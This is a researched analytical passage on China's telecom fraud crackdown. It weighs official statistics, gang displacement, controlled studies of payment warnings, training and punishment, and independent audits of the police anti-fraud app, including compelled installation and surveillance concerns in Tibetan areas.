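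The official totals are hard to reconcile. China Daily reported that other countries returned 57,000 suspects in 2025. In June 2026 the ministry announced a total of 58,000 "since 2025". That would leave only 1,000 for the first months of 2026, when Cambodia alone sent back more than 20,000. The 58,000 probably covers little beyond 2025, and the true total by June 2026 may have been close to 80,000.

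It is also unclear what happened to the 57,000 people who came back in 2025. Prosecutors charged 69,000 people with telecom fraud that year. If everyone who came back was among them, only 12,000 defendants would remain for all the gangs, couriers and recruiters inside China. Many of the 57,000 must have been waiting for trial, faced other charges or never gone to court. Some may have been trafficked workers.

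The raids could plausibly have reduced fraud. The ministry says most of the remaining scam sites are overseas, and losing tens of thousands of workers in a year would hurt any business. If all 57,000 had worked in compounds, they would have made up nearly a fifth of the 300,000 workers in the estimate OHCHR cited.

The timing of the raids fits the fall in recorded cases less neatly. The Kokang raids began in 2023, and the big handovers from Myawaddy took place between February and April 2025, yet the unbroken fall began only in October. Some delay is natural, because victims of a long investment or romance scam may not report it for months. The demolitions at KK Park came after the fall began, so they cannot have started it, but they and the Cambodian raids may have prolonged it.

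A raid's effect also depends on how quickly a gang can replace its workers. A gang that has one person run several AI-written conversations needs fewer recruits to rebuild. This method was still experimental in 2025, but if it becomes common, a fall in fraud caused by a shortage of workers may not last.

### Displacement to new places and victims

Jiang Guoli of the Chinese police's criminal investigation bureau acknowledged in 2025 that many scammers had left China because of the crackdown and carried on abroad, as Wang reported. The gangs continue to spread. In September 2026 Chinese and Malagasy police raided several sites in and around Antananarivo, Madagascar's capital, in the two countries' first joint operation of this kind, according to Xinhua's *Chinese police dismantle transnational fraud ring with 257 suspects detained* (2026). The same article describes a gang with suspects in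 China, Laos, Singapore and Cambodia that targeted elderly people through fake investment projects and handled more than 6 billion yuan ($888 million) in suspected funds.

When a gang moves from Cambodia to Madagascar but keeps calling Chinese pensioners, the number of cases recorded by Chinese police does not fall. It falls only if the gang targets people in other countries instead, and the number of victims worldwide then stays the same.

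Scam gangs have many foreign victims. The IRS's *Scam Center Strike Force announces results* (2026) describes a week in which technology companies cut off millions of accounts that criminals in Southeast Asia were using to defraud Americans. This shows that gangs target Americans, but not that they had recently switched from Chinese victims. Singapore has many Chinese speakers and would plausibly be among the first places to suffer from such a switch, yet the Singapore Police Force's *Scams and Cybercrime Fell by Almost a Quarter in 2025* (2026) reports a decline. Singapore has strong anti-fraud measures of its own, so this is weak evidence against a switch. AI translation does make switching easier than it was.

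Fraud gangs now make more first contacts on online platforms and take more payments in cash and gold. These changes should not reduce the number of recorded cases unless victims who hand over gold are less likely to go to the police.

### Under-reporting and pressure on the police

Many fraud victims never report the crime, out of shame or because they still believe the investment is real. This keeps the recorded total too low, but it can explain a fall in that total only if victims became less willing to report from late 2025. The official figures show no sign of such a change.

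In Beijing, the average loss per case fell by about 1%. It would have risen if victims had stopped reporting small losses or if officers had been turning those victims away. This counts against a change in reporting or recording that affected mainly small frauds, though a similar fall in reporting for losses of every size would not change the average.

Police have reasons to want the fraud figures to look better. In February 2026 State Councilor Wang Xiaohong told a national teleconference to keep up the crackdowns, "leaving no breathing room for telecom fraudsters", according to Xinhua's *China to step up tough crackdown on telecom scams* (2026). Local forces also compete. Guangdong's police boasted of ranking first in the country for coordinated operations launched, and Beijing's claimed one of the highest rates of returning money to victims. Neither claim shows that officers had a numerical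 target for recorded cases, but if they did, the simplest way to meet it would be to open fewer cases.

In 2025, prosecutors made police open 17,000 criminal cases that officers had wrongly left unopened and drop 44,000 that they should not have opened. Prosecutors also worked with the police ministry to clear 278,000 stalled cases. These figures cover all crimes. The corrections alone are too few to produce a double-digit fall in a country where prosecutors charged 1.4 million people that year, but officers who expect prosecutors to check may become slower to open a case. The procuratorate ended its own rankings of local offices' case data in October 2024, which suggests it saw a risk in judging officials by such numbers.

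Pressure would normally push solved cases up, and they fell. That makes outright invention of successes less likely, at least in the solved figures.

### The general fall in recorded crime

Telecom fraud has fallen at about the same rate as crime in general. In 2025, all recorded crime fell by 12.8% and solved telecom fraud cases fell by 12%. In the first half of 2026, recorded telecom fraud fell by 15.6%, which the ministry presented as a success of its anti-fraud work, but all recorded crime fell by 16.5%, so telecom fraud's share of all crime rose slightly.

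Traditional theft, robbery and fraud also fell, by 38.9% in the first half of 2026. This weakens the case that the anti-fraud system caused the fall in telecom fraud, but doesn't settle it, because crimes can fall together for different reasons. Traditional crime may have fallen partly because people carry less cash and cameras cover more streets, and neither change would stop a scammer calling from Cambodia. Without the system's warnings and payment stops, telecom fraud might have risen as thieves switched to it.

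A factor that affects every kind of crime, such as a change in how readily police open cases, could also have influenced the figures. Violent crime offers a rough test, because police can less easily ignore a killing than a minor theft. Serious violent crime fell by 4.7% in 2025, while theft, robbery and fraud fell by 21.2%. One would expect this pattern if police had become less willing to record minor offences, or if theft had become harder to commit. The official figures alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

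### Data that would separate the explanations

Each explanation predicts a different pattern in data that the published totals leave out.

| Explanation | Data needed | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings, blocking and payment checks work | Monthly cases and losses by city, with the date each measure started | Cases fall soon after each city adopts a measure, and not before |
| Raids removed the gangs | Recorded cases by the country the fraudsters worked from | The fall is concentrated in fraud from the places police raided |
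| Gangs turned to foreign victims | Victim lists from seized compounds, by nationality and month | The share of Chinese victims drops while the total holds steady |
| Victims report less | A yearly household survey that asks about fraud and whether people reported it | As many people say they lost money, but fewer went to the police |
| Police open fewer cases | Reports of fraud to the police beside the number of cases opened | Reports hold steady while opened cases fall |
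| Crime in general is falling | Telecom fraud and other crimes by province | Telecom fraud falls most where other crime falls most, whatever the local anti-fraud measures |

The police ministry probably already has most of this information. It calculates falls in recorded cases and shares of total losses, and its officers question the suspects and search the phones that other countries hand over. The main exception is the household survey, which someone other than the police would need to run because its purpose is to check their count.

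## What controlled studies show about single measures

A controlled study can isolate the effect of one measure because it compares people who received a warning, a lesson or a punishment with similar people who did not. National totals combine the effects of all measures. Researchers have run controlled studies on payment warnings and training, and a few on punishment. No published study appears to have measured how much fraud the Anti-Fraud Law, the Center's app or the 2020 Card Breaking Campaign prevented.

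### Warnings at the moment of payment

The best Chinese test was on Alipay, the country's largest third-party payment platform. Its risk software, developed with the Ministry of Public Security, shows users a pop-up when a payment looks like fraud. For two months, Wen, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Mental States*, randomly gave some of these users one of two new wordings. More than 4 million users saw the usual pop-up, headed "Beware of Fraud", with a list of common scams. Another 43,015 saw a blunter warning that the payment was highly likely to be deceptive and the money would be hard to recover. Another 153,470 saw the heading "You may be scammed", the names of specific tricks such as serial paid tasks, and advice to check the order on the official platform before paying.

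Fraud cases followed 0.24% of the usual warnings, 0.13% of the blunt ones and 0.17% of those that named specific tricks. The paper prints these rates without a per cent sign, but its test statistics fit only percentages. By these rates, the blunt warnings cut fraud by 46% and the specific ones by 29%. Wen and colleagues report cuts of 62.3% and 45.8%, which average to their headline figure of 54%. These larger figures do not follow from the rates in the paper, so the smaller ones are safer to use.

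The blunt text prevented about 110 frauds per 100,000 warnings. But the share of warnings followed by a legitimate payment fell from 94.6% to 90.4%, so about 38 people abandoned a legitimate payment for each fraud prevented.

Every user in the test saw some warning, so the result does not show how much fraud a pop-up prevents compared with no pop-up. The researchers changed the heading, icon and advice together, so it is impossible to tell which change helped. They did not follow people who gave up on Alipay and then paid by bank transfer, as a fraudster would probably suggest. Some of the authors worked for Ant Group, Alipay's operator. Two months may also be too short to show whether users stop reading warnings that their payment is "highly likely" to be fraud when it almost never is.

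The law also lets banks delay suspicious payments, but there seems to be no similar test of delays. *The impact of time pressure and type of fraud on susceptibility* examines how time pressure affects people's judgement of online fraud, but this cannot show whether a bank's delay gives victims time to think or fraudsters time to coach them.

### Why victims dismiss warnings

Before they designed the pop-ups, Wen and colleagues interviewed 17 victims aged 18 to 25, 15 of them women. Nine had seen a warning as they paid, and six had skipped it. Some took it for a general notice or a fault in the app, and two asked the fraudster about it.

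Interviews with older victims suggest that payment warnings come late, when people have already accepted the fraudster's story. For *Psychological Processes of Telecommunications Fraud*, Huang, Gao and colleagues (2026) phoned 71 people in Chongqing who had reported a fraud from early 2024. In the victims' accounts, the fraudster first established a believable identity, then raised their hopes or fears, and by the time they were paying they found it hard to stop. The accounts rely on memory, and the researchers did not interview people who had broken off contact in time, so the study cannot show what would have saved the victims.

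Fraudsters often include the police in their stories. One participant was told that they might be a money-laundering suspect. Such victims may then distrust real officers, but the study suggests that people who have lost money to a fake officer may still trust a real one if they can verify the contact. The Chongqing police helped with recruitment so that victims could check that the invitation was not another scam.

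Relatives do not have this problem, but they often fail too. Besides Chinese posts, Wang and colleagues studied 13,082 English-language Reddit posts about scams on older people. Relatives had spotted the scam in 74.4% of the Reddit posts, and banks or other institutions in 2.3%. The gap is partly due to who writes such posts, but it suggests that families notice things that a payment system misses.

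Relatives' success depended on the kind of scam. Among the Reddit posts that recorded a reaction, the older person resisted or carried on in 90.7% of romance scams and 86.3% of investment scams, but in only 31.5% of scams where the fraudster posed as an organisation or authority. Victims seem to stop believing a fake police officer fairly quickly once a relative steps in, but to go on trusting an online partner. If the same is true in China, relatives' persuasion will often fail against fake investment schemes, which cause about 40% of losses there.

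The Chinese posts show how this happens in a family. One grandchild got back more than 100,000 yuan by reporting several sellers who gave health lectures. The grandfather accepted that those sellers were swindlers but still went to a new lecture, sure that it was genuine. In another family, relatives spent a day persuading a grandmother to return an oxygen machine, but she changed her mind when the great-aunt who had introduced the seller phoned. Many of these sales took place in person, so the Anti-Fraud Law would not cover them.

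Some Tieba users also wrote that the police had treated an older person's voluntary transfer as a civil dispute. That leaves the family without an investigation and keeps the loss out of the recorded cases. Only 9.4% of the posts that mentioned what happened to the money reported getting any of it back.

### Warning calls and home visits

Nobody seems to have published a controlled test of dissuasion, which is meant for people who ignore a text or a pop-up. Qingdao's police reported a loss rate of 0.05%, but they had no comparison group. That rate is lower than the 0.24% for Alipay's usual pop-up, though the police may have warned more people who were never in danger.

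The closest experiments are American, and *Do Awareness Campaigns Reduce Financial Fraud?* (Jensen, Gerlings and Ferwerda, 2024) describes two of them. In one, conducted in 2003, volunteers for the AARP Foundation, a charity for older Americans, phoned people listed on call sheets the FBI had seized from fraudsters. They reached 119 people and, at random, either warned them about telephone fraud or asked them about television. Within five days another caller made a fake sales pitch, and those who had been warned were significantly less likely to fall for it.

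Scheibe and colleagues (2014) did much the same with 895 past victims and made the fake pitch two or four weeks later. A warning about the exact scam led more people to refuse outright, but its effect seemed to fade more than that of a warning about a different scam.

These results support phoning people on a fraudster's list before the fraud starts, which Chinese police do when an alert reaches them early enough. They provide little evidence on whether a call would help someone who has trusted an online partner for two months.

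The 21 Chinese officers interviewed for Zhou's *Policing Cyber Fraud in China* (2025) said their work was effective in preventing fraud, but also that it pushed crime elsewhere and that the gangs' transnational organisation made them hard to police. Zhou's analysis suggests that policing is not the only cause of this displacement. *A Cat and Mouse Game* (2026) looks at how gangs have adapted since 2023, including through concert ticket scams and airline refund fraud. Sun and Gu (2026) interviewed 36 frontline officers in Beijing, Shanghai, Wenzhou and Yiwu and describe a "pyramid" of responses that officers adjust to the case.

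Officers are a good source on how gangs change their methods, but they are less reliable judges of their own success, because an officer who talks someone out of a payment cannot know whether that person would have stopped anyway.

### Public education

In their own study, Jensen and colleagues examined a mass warning that Spar Nord, a Danish bank, sent through its online banking service to clients over 40 in late September 2020. It advised them to hang up on anyone who asked for their login code and to call the bank. The researchers collected data on 247 clients who had fallen victim to fraud in the six months before or after the message and on 1,200 other clients. The message suited the threat, since criminals had obtained login details by phone in 149 of the 247 cases.

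The controlled studies used two designs. One, difference-in-differences, compares the change in an outcome over time in a group that received a measure with the change in a group that did not. If the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, the difference between the changes is the effect of the measure.

Regression discontinuity compares people just above a cut-off, here the age of 40, with people just below it. Because the two groups are otherwise alike, a jump in the outcome at the cut-off is the effect of the measure.

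Neither design found a significant effect. The raw figures show no sign of one either, since the share of victims rose more after the message among clients over 40 than among younger ones. But the test at the age cut-off included only 37 victims, too few to detect a small benefit. In the published tables, the models' starting point corresponds to a fraud probability of 1 when it should be close to zero, so the size of the estimates is hard to interpret. The study also cannot show how many clients read the message.

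An anti-fraud expert at the bank told the researchers that there was "something weird" about the police or a bank warning people not to trust callers from the police or a bank. Chinese police face the same problem when they warn people about such calls.

Short required lessons work better, at least in tests. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Burke and colleagues, who randomly gave 2,600 members of a US internet panel a short video about investment fraud, a short text about it, or nothing. Participants then considered three investments, two with signs of fraud. Those who had received a lesson were significantly less interested in the fraudulent ones. The effect faded, but it lasted at least six months if people got a reminder after three months.

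In China, Yuan and colleagues randomly assigned 846 students to talk with their AI fraudster or to read the police ministry's material on the same kind of scam. On an eight-question quiz afterward, the students who had talked to the AI scored 0.86 points higher after adjustment for background, a small effect of about 0.15 standard deviations. The printed group averages, 35.06 and 34.73, differ by much less, and that difference would not be statistically significant, so there is a mistake somewhere in the paper.

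The two groups also had 391 and 455 students, a more uneven split than chance would usually produce if the researchers had aimed for equal groups. More students may have quit the AI conversation than the reading. If the least interested ones quit, the results would overstate how well the conversation worked.

The 92% of students who had already had anti-fraud education scored no better than the 8% who had not, a result that matters more for China's campaigns. This is weak evidence that the education is useless, because the second group had only 68 people and university students also learn a lot about fraud from posters and friends. But it suggests that another lecture would add little.

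Yuan and colleagues tested students only once, straight after the exercise. *ShieldUp! (2025)* describes a more demanding trial with 3,000 people in India, who played a scam-training game, watched awareness videos or played an unrelated game. The researchers tested them before, straight afterwards and 21 days later. The tests included genuine offers, which helps to show whether training makes people better at recognising scams or merely more suspicious. Neither trial measured money lost. *Communicating telecom fraud risk in anti-telefraud messages* reports a set of Chinese experiments on whether messages should describe fraud as a war or a disease. Those experiments measured attitudes and intentions, not losses.

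One Chinese estimate does link publicity to a lower chance of large losses. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A Framework for Analyzing Fraud Risk Warning and Interference Effects*, used 31,347 cases from one city's anti-fraud centre to build a Bayesian network, a diagram in which probabilities connect causes to outcomes. In their model, publicity reduces the chance of a loss above 300,000 yuan by 2%. But five experts, including two anti-fraud officers, drew the connections and corrected some of the probabilities, so the result partly reflects what they already believed. The data also cover only fraud cases, so they cannot show whether publicity stops people from becoming victims. Hu, Li and colleagues work at the police ministry's university.

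### Punishment

*Deterrent Impact of Penal Policies on Telecom-Fraud in China (2026)* uses 108,478 cases to examine how aggravating factors, the circumstances for which the law prescribes a heavier penalty, affect later fraud trends. Courts do not impose heavy sentences at random, and even a sample this large does not correct the bias that can result. Cities where fraud is growing will probably see more heavy sentences, which could make punishment look useless. A crackdown that brings heavier sentences may also bring more warnings and account checks, which could make punishment look more effective than it is.

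The evidence on financial crime in general is stronger. *The effect of prison sentences on financial crime*, a research summary from the Shanghai University of Finance and Economics, covers a study in which prison reduced reoffending. The reduction did not appear until two years after sentencing. The average sentence was 142 days, so offenders were long out of prison by then, and the researchers attributed the reduction to deterrence and rehabilitation.

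In fraud cases, a prison sentence also made the offender's colleagues 27 percentage points less likely to commit a financial crime within three years. A drop that large is possible only if more than a quarter of them would otherwise have offended, so the workplaces studied must have been unusual.

A similar effect is plausible among Chinese students or villagers who rent out their phone cards and see a neighbour go to prison. It is much less plausible among workers in a locked compound, who cannot leave in response to harsher sentences.

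The steep drop in Chinese prosecutions for aiding cybercrime in 2025 provides another rough test of deterrence. If the threat of prison had been holding back the trade in accounts, fraud might have risen, but recorded cases fell late that year. This is weak evidence against deterrence, because the raids on compounds came in the same year and account lenders still risked detention and fines.

### Measures that rest on official claims

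The most specific claim for identity checks comes from a carrier. *China Mobile Phone Number Case Study* (2025), from the mobile industry's trade association, GSMA, describes a pop-up that asks anyone who puts a SIM card into a different phone to verify their identity. In one unnamed city, the carrier found more than 1.4 million cards whose users did not match their registered owners. Fraud cases involving such cards fell by 79%.

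But the company chose which city to report, and the 79% covers only one kind of case. Gangs may have switched to helpers who use their own cards. The document also projects 2.49 million yuan in prevented losses for every thousand users. For 1.4 million users, that would be about 3.5 billion yuan, more than Guangdong police claimed to have saved or recovered across the province in 2025.

Critics of identity checks can also draw unsupported conclusions from fraud trends. In a question published by the Hong Kong government, the legislator Dennis Lam cited reports that phone fraud had stayed high since the city introduced real-name registration for SIM cards. That does not show that registration failed, because fraud might have risen further without it.

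Tianhe, a district of Guangzhou, used AI calls, full-screen phone messages and door-to-door visits in its anti-fraud work, which its report to the local legislature links to a 5.5% fall in cases. Reports of fraud to the police fell by only 2.1%, so police seem to have opened cases for a slightly smaller share of reports. That change would account for more than half of the fall in cases.

| Measure | Best evidence | What it supports |
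|---|---|---|
| Payment pop-ups | Randomised test on Alipay (Wen and colleagues) | Specific, direct wording works better than a general notice |
| Warning calls before a scam takes hold | Two US experiments with fake sales pitches | People resist better for days or weeks |
| Calls and visits in the middle of a scam | Police figures with no comparison group | Official claim only |
| Mass messages | Danish bank study (Jensen and colleagues) | No detectable effect |
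| Short lessons and AI role play | Randomised trials with quizzes or invented investments | Better recognition, with no evidence on losses |
| Prison | Study of financial offenders (SUFE) | Less reoffending, with no evidence on overseas gangs |
| SIM identity checks | One carrier's figures for one city (GSMA) | Official or company claim only |
| Call blocking, payment freezes and the Center's app | Totals of calls, money and downloads | Official claim only |

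### How to test the rest

The Anti-Fraud Law took effect nationwide on the same day, so no province can serve as a comparison. Local measures are easier to study. China Mobile's SIM check runs in 16 provinces. If the provinces adopted it in different months, researchers could use difference-in-differences to compare monthly losses in provinces that already had the check with losses in those that did not yet have it. The same approach would work for the default block on foreign calls or the spoken warnings that China Mobile tried in Yunnan.

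Two things could bias the comparison. Provinces where fraud is rising may adopt a measure first, and sudden rises often reverse on their own. Gangs may also move their calls to provinces that don't yet have the measure, which would increase fraud there and make the measure look more effective than it is. Randomizing the order in which provinces start would solve the first problem, and counting losses across all provinces would show how serious the second is.

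Where a numerical score decides who gets a home visit, researchers could run an even cleaner test by comparing people just above the cut-off with people just below it, as Jensen and colleagues did with age.

Police could also use a lottery to decide whom to visit among people with the same score. Officers cannot visit everyone the software flags, so a lottery would not reduce the number of people who get help. If 0.05% of people who get only a phone call later lose money, as in Qingdao, a trial would need about 440,000 people in each group to detect a one-quarter drop in that rate. A city of Qingdao's size could enroll enough people in about a year, but it could not visit that many, so it would have to test a step that takes less police time, such as a second call. The trial should measure losses from bank records, because the police who give the warnings also decide which losses become recorded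 cases.

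## What software audits and testimony show about surveillance

Nobody has measured how much fraud the Center's app prevents, but two groups outside China have examined what information it can collect about its users. Their findings, and the accounts of people who had to install the app, are the main public evidence on how much surveillance the anti-fraud system involves. Most of this evidence comes from critics of the Chinese government, and the replies come from the police and state media.

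### Two examinations of the app

The US-funded Open Technology Fund, which supports tools for getting around internet censorship, reviewed the iPhone version in 2022. wkrp's *"Anti-fraud" (反诈) spyware apps, phone inspections in China* (2024), a discussion on the code-sharing site GitHub, quotes the review at length. The reviewers could read the code but saw little of it running, because most functions require a Chinese phone number. One contributor doubted that anyone in China could safely lend researchers a number, since the authorities can identify the person it belongs to. Real-name registration, which is supposed to expose fraudsters, therefore also makes the police's software harder to check.

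The reviewers found that the app could use the phone's location, camera and microphone. It also contained components that can read text in pictures and recognise faces and voices. The reviewers warned that these could serve the app's stated purpose or work against users without their knowledge. Face recognition has an obvious use because users scan their faces to register, but the use of voice recognition is less clear.

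The developers had made the app's code harder to follow by adding instructions that do nothing and loops that hide the order of the steps. They left the function names readable, so the reviewers could still find the parts they wanted to examine. Hiding the code this way is weak evidence of spying, because the developers may have wanted to stop gangs from studying the app and learning how to avoid its warnings.

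The extracts list the server addresses the app contacts. Some are for police logins and for uploading conversations, transfer records and details of suspects, so officers seem to use the same software to build case files. The list shows what the app can send when somebody files a report, but not whether it sends anything at other times.

Turquoise Roof, a research network that studies Tibet, examined the Android version of the app in *Weaponising Big Data* (2024), working with Tibet Watch, a monitoring group in London. Turquoise Roof ran version 2.0.12 in a sandbox, an isolated environment that records what a program does. The app had permission to receive and read text messages, read the call log and browser history, see which other apps were running, take photographs and place its own windows on top of other apps. It also sent traffic through unusual network ports. Turquoise Roof considered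 this a possible way to avoid monitoring, though many harmless programs do the same.

These results almost entirely describe what the app is permitted to do. Turquoise Roof did not report observing the app send text messages, call records or browsing history from the phone.

According to an editor's note that Turquoise Roof reprinted, the Open Technology Fund's reviewers also found security vulnerabilities but decided not to tell the developers, because they thought it risky to deal with a "potentially sensitive adversary". If the developers never found the vulnerabilities themselves, fraud gangs might have, and an app that holds ID numbers and face scans would be a valuable target.

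No later public audit appears to exist, and the app has changed since. Neither group could examine the AI-detection function added in May 2026.

### What a permission proves

A permission lets an app use a function or a kind of data on the phone, such as the call log. The permission does not prove that the app read the log, that it sent the data to a server, or that a police officer looked at it.

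There is stronger evidence of surveillance by a different police app, Clean Net Guard, which the authorities in Xinjiang used on Uyghurs. Turquoise Roof quotes the anthropologist Darren Byler, who described how it searched phones for thousands of flagged images and texts linked to Islam and Uyghur history. Neither examination of the Center's app reported anything like this.

Some of the permissions may not work. Newer versions of Android do not let a downloaded app read the device's log files or the browser's history, even if it requests permission, and Turquoise Roof did not take this into account. But an app that the phone's maker builds into the system can get more access, and a contributor to the GitHub discussion said that Xiaomi installs the Center's app this way. Nobody seems to have published an examination of a built-in copy.

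Human Rights Watch (2025), relying on Turquoise Roof, wrote that the app can collect private messages, call records and browser history without users' knowledge or consent, so it is not a second source for the claim. Android does ask users before an app can read their texts or call log, but their consent means little if a police officer is waiting for them to tap "allow".

Fraud detection plausibly needs some of these permissions more than others.

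| Access | Possible use against fraud | Does fraud detection need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming texts | Flag a scam message when it arrives | Plausibly, though the phone could check the message itself |
| Stored texts | Attach an old message to a report | No, the user could select the message |
| Call log | Recognise suspect numbers | Partly; iPhones can match calls to a list without showing an app the log |
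| Other apps on the phone | Find known fake trading apps | Yes, but the same check can reveal censorship-circumvention tools |
| Windows over other apps | Show a warning during a call or payment | Plausibly |
| Camera and face scan | Confirm who the user is | Only for identity checks, not for warnings |
| Contacts | Reach relatives if the user does not answer | No, police can find relatives in other ways |
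| Browser history | Find past visits to scam sites | Hardly, because a warning has to come before the victim pays |

What the police can learn about calls depends as much on where the app checks numbers as on its permission to see them. If the phone compares incoming calls with a downloaded list of scam numbers, the police learn nothing about legitimate calls, but if it sends every number to a server, they get a record of who calls whom. The permission is the same in both cases, so only someone who can watch the working app's traffic could tell them apart.

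*Popular Chinese anti-fraud app slammed by Western media* (2021), an article in the state-run newspaper Global Times, includes a story that suggests some information about calls leaves the phone. A man who had installed the app spoke to his son by phone and then received a warning call, and the police later exposed the gang his son belonged to. If the story is accurate, the father's app or his carrier must have passed on some information about an ordinary family call. The newspaper presented the case as a success, and it was successful as fraud control.

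### What the police say they do with the data

The police ministry presents the app as a tool for warnings, reports and advice. In the app's privacy statement, which the business news site Quartz quoted in October 2021, the ministry said it collected users' ID numbers, details of their devices and anything they uploaded to report a scam, such as screenshots, call logs and texts. It promised not to disclose this information to the public or any third party without consent, except in "situations involving national security".

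This list is much shorter than the list of permissions. Either the app checks most data on the phone without keeping it, or the statement is incomplete, and the two examinations could not establish which. Global Times pointed to the ministry's promise to process information only when necessary and as little as possible. No independent body has published a check of that promise. The ministry also took no responsibility for what other companies do with users' information, and referred users to the privacy policies of the security company Antiy and the service Youmeng+. The ministry's federated computing, which China Daily reported, does not restrict what the police may do with data they already hold.

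The national security exception matters because the same ministry also carries out political policing. At a national meeting of police chiefs in January 2024, the ministry ranked defending "political security" second among its missions, behind only the Communist Party's absolute leadership, according to Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies (NIDS). Valentin Weber, a researcher at the German Council on Foreign Relations, told Quartz that there were "few to no limits" on what data the authorities could collect or how they could use it, but this describes their legal power, not what they have done with the app.

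### Compulsory installation

The best-supported criticism is that many people did not choose to install the app. Xue saw and photographed the guards who made visitors download it at the Shenzhen exhibition centre (*Anti-fraud app from Chinese police sees soaring downloads*, 2021). Reviewers in Apple's store wrote that staff at a vaccination site and a guard at an apartment building had made similar demands. Others blamed employers, police patrols and their children's schools, according to Vice's *The Hottest App in China Is Made by the Police*.

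Anyone can write an anonymous review, and nobody knows how many downloads were forced. But the complaints came from people in different situations, and a reporter saw the same thing happen. The Financial Times also reported that the ministry only recommended the app, while many local government agencies required it for their employees and for people they dealt with, such as students and tenants.

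Leopold Chen, a student journalist in Hong Kong, described two people's experiences in 2022. One of them, Gary Kuang, a Hong Konger living in Foshan, falsely told a police officer who stopped him in the street that he had the anti-fraud app. When he refused to show his phone, police held him at a station for two hours. His college also wanted students to post a screenshot proving they had installed the app. He refused, and the college did nothing.

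The other was a student union member in Shenzhen, who said her university's campaign was voluntary. The union held prize draws for students who downloaded the app, offering speakers and earphones donated by the district police, but stopped after some students complained about privacy. Both students used false names, and nothing in Chen's article indicates that anyone else confirmed their accounts. The accounts suggest that pressure varied widely from place to place and that complaints sometimes worked.

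Quotas probably explain much of the pressure. The student in Shenzhen had heard from friends in police families that each officer had to sign up at least five people. Human Rights Watch reports that Party workers complained publicly about monthly installation targets that counted in their performance reviews. Such a target would explain why, according to one reviewer, two traffic officers who had stopped a rider for not wearing a helmet then asked the rider to install an anti-fraud app.

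Most of these accounts date from 2021, when the campaign was new, so they are weak evidence about how often people have to install the app today.

### Questions about foreign websites

In September 2021 the Financial Times reported that Chinese police were using the app to identify and question people who had read foreign financial news. According to an extract in Slashdot's *China Uses Anti-fraud App To Track Access To Overseas Financial News Sites*, police contacted a Shanghai user who had opened a US financial news service. They asked whether he had contacts abroad and whether he regularly visited overseas websites. A user in Shandong told the newspaper that the app had recorded his visits to "highly dangerous" foreign information providers, including Bloomberg.

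Other outlets repeated the story, including Quartz and finews.asia in *China Taps Anti-Scam App to Track User Access to Financial News*, but they all relied on the Financial Times report and its anonymous users. Global Times objected that the Financial Times had not explained why the police made contact, or whether the users had also visited suspicious sites. The objection is reasonable, but Global Times's own evidence was weaker. It had spoken to some users whom the police had never summoned, which shows very little about an app on 200 million phones.

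The Shanghai user thought the police were genuinely worried about foreign scams. A crude fraud filter could well flag Bloomberg, because many scams use investment sites hosted abroad. An officer would ask about foreign contacts whether he suspected a scam or was looking for political ties. The report is moderate evidence that police questioned people about ordinary reading, but it does not establish their motive.

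Warnings about software for getting past China's internet controls are harder to explain as fraud prevention. The GitHub discussion includes a photograph, published by the US government-funded broadcaster Radio Free Asia, of two texts signed by the Hubei police. They told the phone's owner that the police had detected "wall-jumping" software, that using it broke the Cybersecurity Law, and that the owner should stop. Neither mentioned fraud. A phone repairer in Guangdong told Radio Free Asia that the Center's app could detect such software.

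The evidence for a link to the app is weak, however. wkrp presumed that the app had reported the Hubei phone. wkrp also identified five server addresses that might lead to a list of banned tools, but had not found such a list. The repairer gave no technical explanation in the published extract. A photograph of a text does not prove who sent it, and fake police messages are a common scam.

The police may not need the app to know which sites people visit. Another contributor to the discussion connected a laptop to the internet through a phone on China Mobile's network, without installing the app. A text from 96110 warned that the laptop was visiting a scam website, and about a minute later a recorded call repeated the warning. When the contributor tried again, another text arrived. The carrier, or a system connected to it, must have recognised the site.

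This is one person's recollection, but it fits the industry ministry's blocking system and the Shanghai police's plan to get data on potential victims from the telecoms regulator. If the experience is typical, deleting the app does not stop the monitoring, and an audit of the app misses much of it.

A network that can recognise visits to scam sites can recognise visits to any other site that someone adds to its list. At least one company, Geedge, has worked on both scam detection and censorship. It supplies censorship and surveillance systems to governments including those of Myanmar, Pakistan, Ethiopia and Kazakhstan. Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025) reports that leaked documents describe its test projects in Xinjiang, Fujian and Jiangsu. The Jiangsu project was for scam detection, according to a copy of the article on NewEurasia.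 The researchers who studied the leak also found that Geedge shared data on its clients' internet users with students at a Chinese research laboratory. The documents do not show that the Jiangsu police used the scam system for censorship.

### Checkpoints in Tibetan areas

In Tibetan areas, people can go to prison for what is on their phones. Human Rights Watch has counted more than 60 reported arrests of Tibetans since 2021 over phone and internet use, such as keeping banned images or contacting people abroad. In 2021 it documented four monks who received sentences of up to 20 years for contacting monks of their order in Nepal.

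In Tibet Watch's *Forced to install phone app at security checkpoints* (2023), a young man from Golog, in Qinghai province, described what he experienced on his journeys home from school. Police at checkpoints searched bags and phones and told travellers to install the Center's app. Anyone who had deleted it by the next checkpoint had to install it again. He removed it each time he got home. His claim that the app also records sound and shares photographs came from other Tibetans, and neither examination confirmed it.

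A monk from Ngaba, in Sichuan province, separately said in December 2023 that people there had to install the app. Both men had fled into exile and spoke to an organisation that campaigns on Tibet, so independent corroboration matters.

Some of the evidence that police pressed Tibetans to install the app comes from the Chinese authorities. In November 2021, officials in Driru county in the Tibet Autonomous Region described putting up 400 posters and teaching residents to download the app. In October 2022, a post by the county's police told people who had just taken a COVID test to ask an officer to check that the app was properly installed and its warnings switched on. The post presented this as a service, but few people would feel free to refuse in a county where police had arrested residents on suspicion of contacting exiles. Together, these sources make it very likely that police pressed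 Tibetans to install the app, and likely that some had no choice.

The evidence that police used the app's data against Tibetans is much weaker. Human Rights Watch describes no arrest in which police traced the person through the app. Police instead searched phones, monitored WeChat and paid informers. An officer who can make someone unlock a phone at a checkpoint can read it without the app. The app could give police access between checkpoints, but the student from Golog deleted it when he got home.

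Turquoise Roof suspects that the app's data reaches the Tibet Underworld Criminal Integrated Intelligence Application Platform, a police database in the Tibet Autonomous Region. The platform combines emergency calls, case files and records on "key personnel", people the authorities consider a threat to stability. The app belongs to a unit of the ministry's Criminal Investigation Bureau, and Turquoise Roof argues it would be surprising if data from one criminal investigation system did not feed another.

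Turquoise Roof treats surveillance through the app as an established fact in its summary but calls it a hypothesis in its conclusion. The procurement documents it studied cannot settle the question, because police began upgrading the platform in November 2020, four months before the app came out. The project's budget was also only 900,000 yuan, or about $135,000 at the time. Turquoise Roof gives it as $600,000, which seems to be a conversion error.

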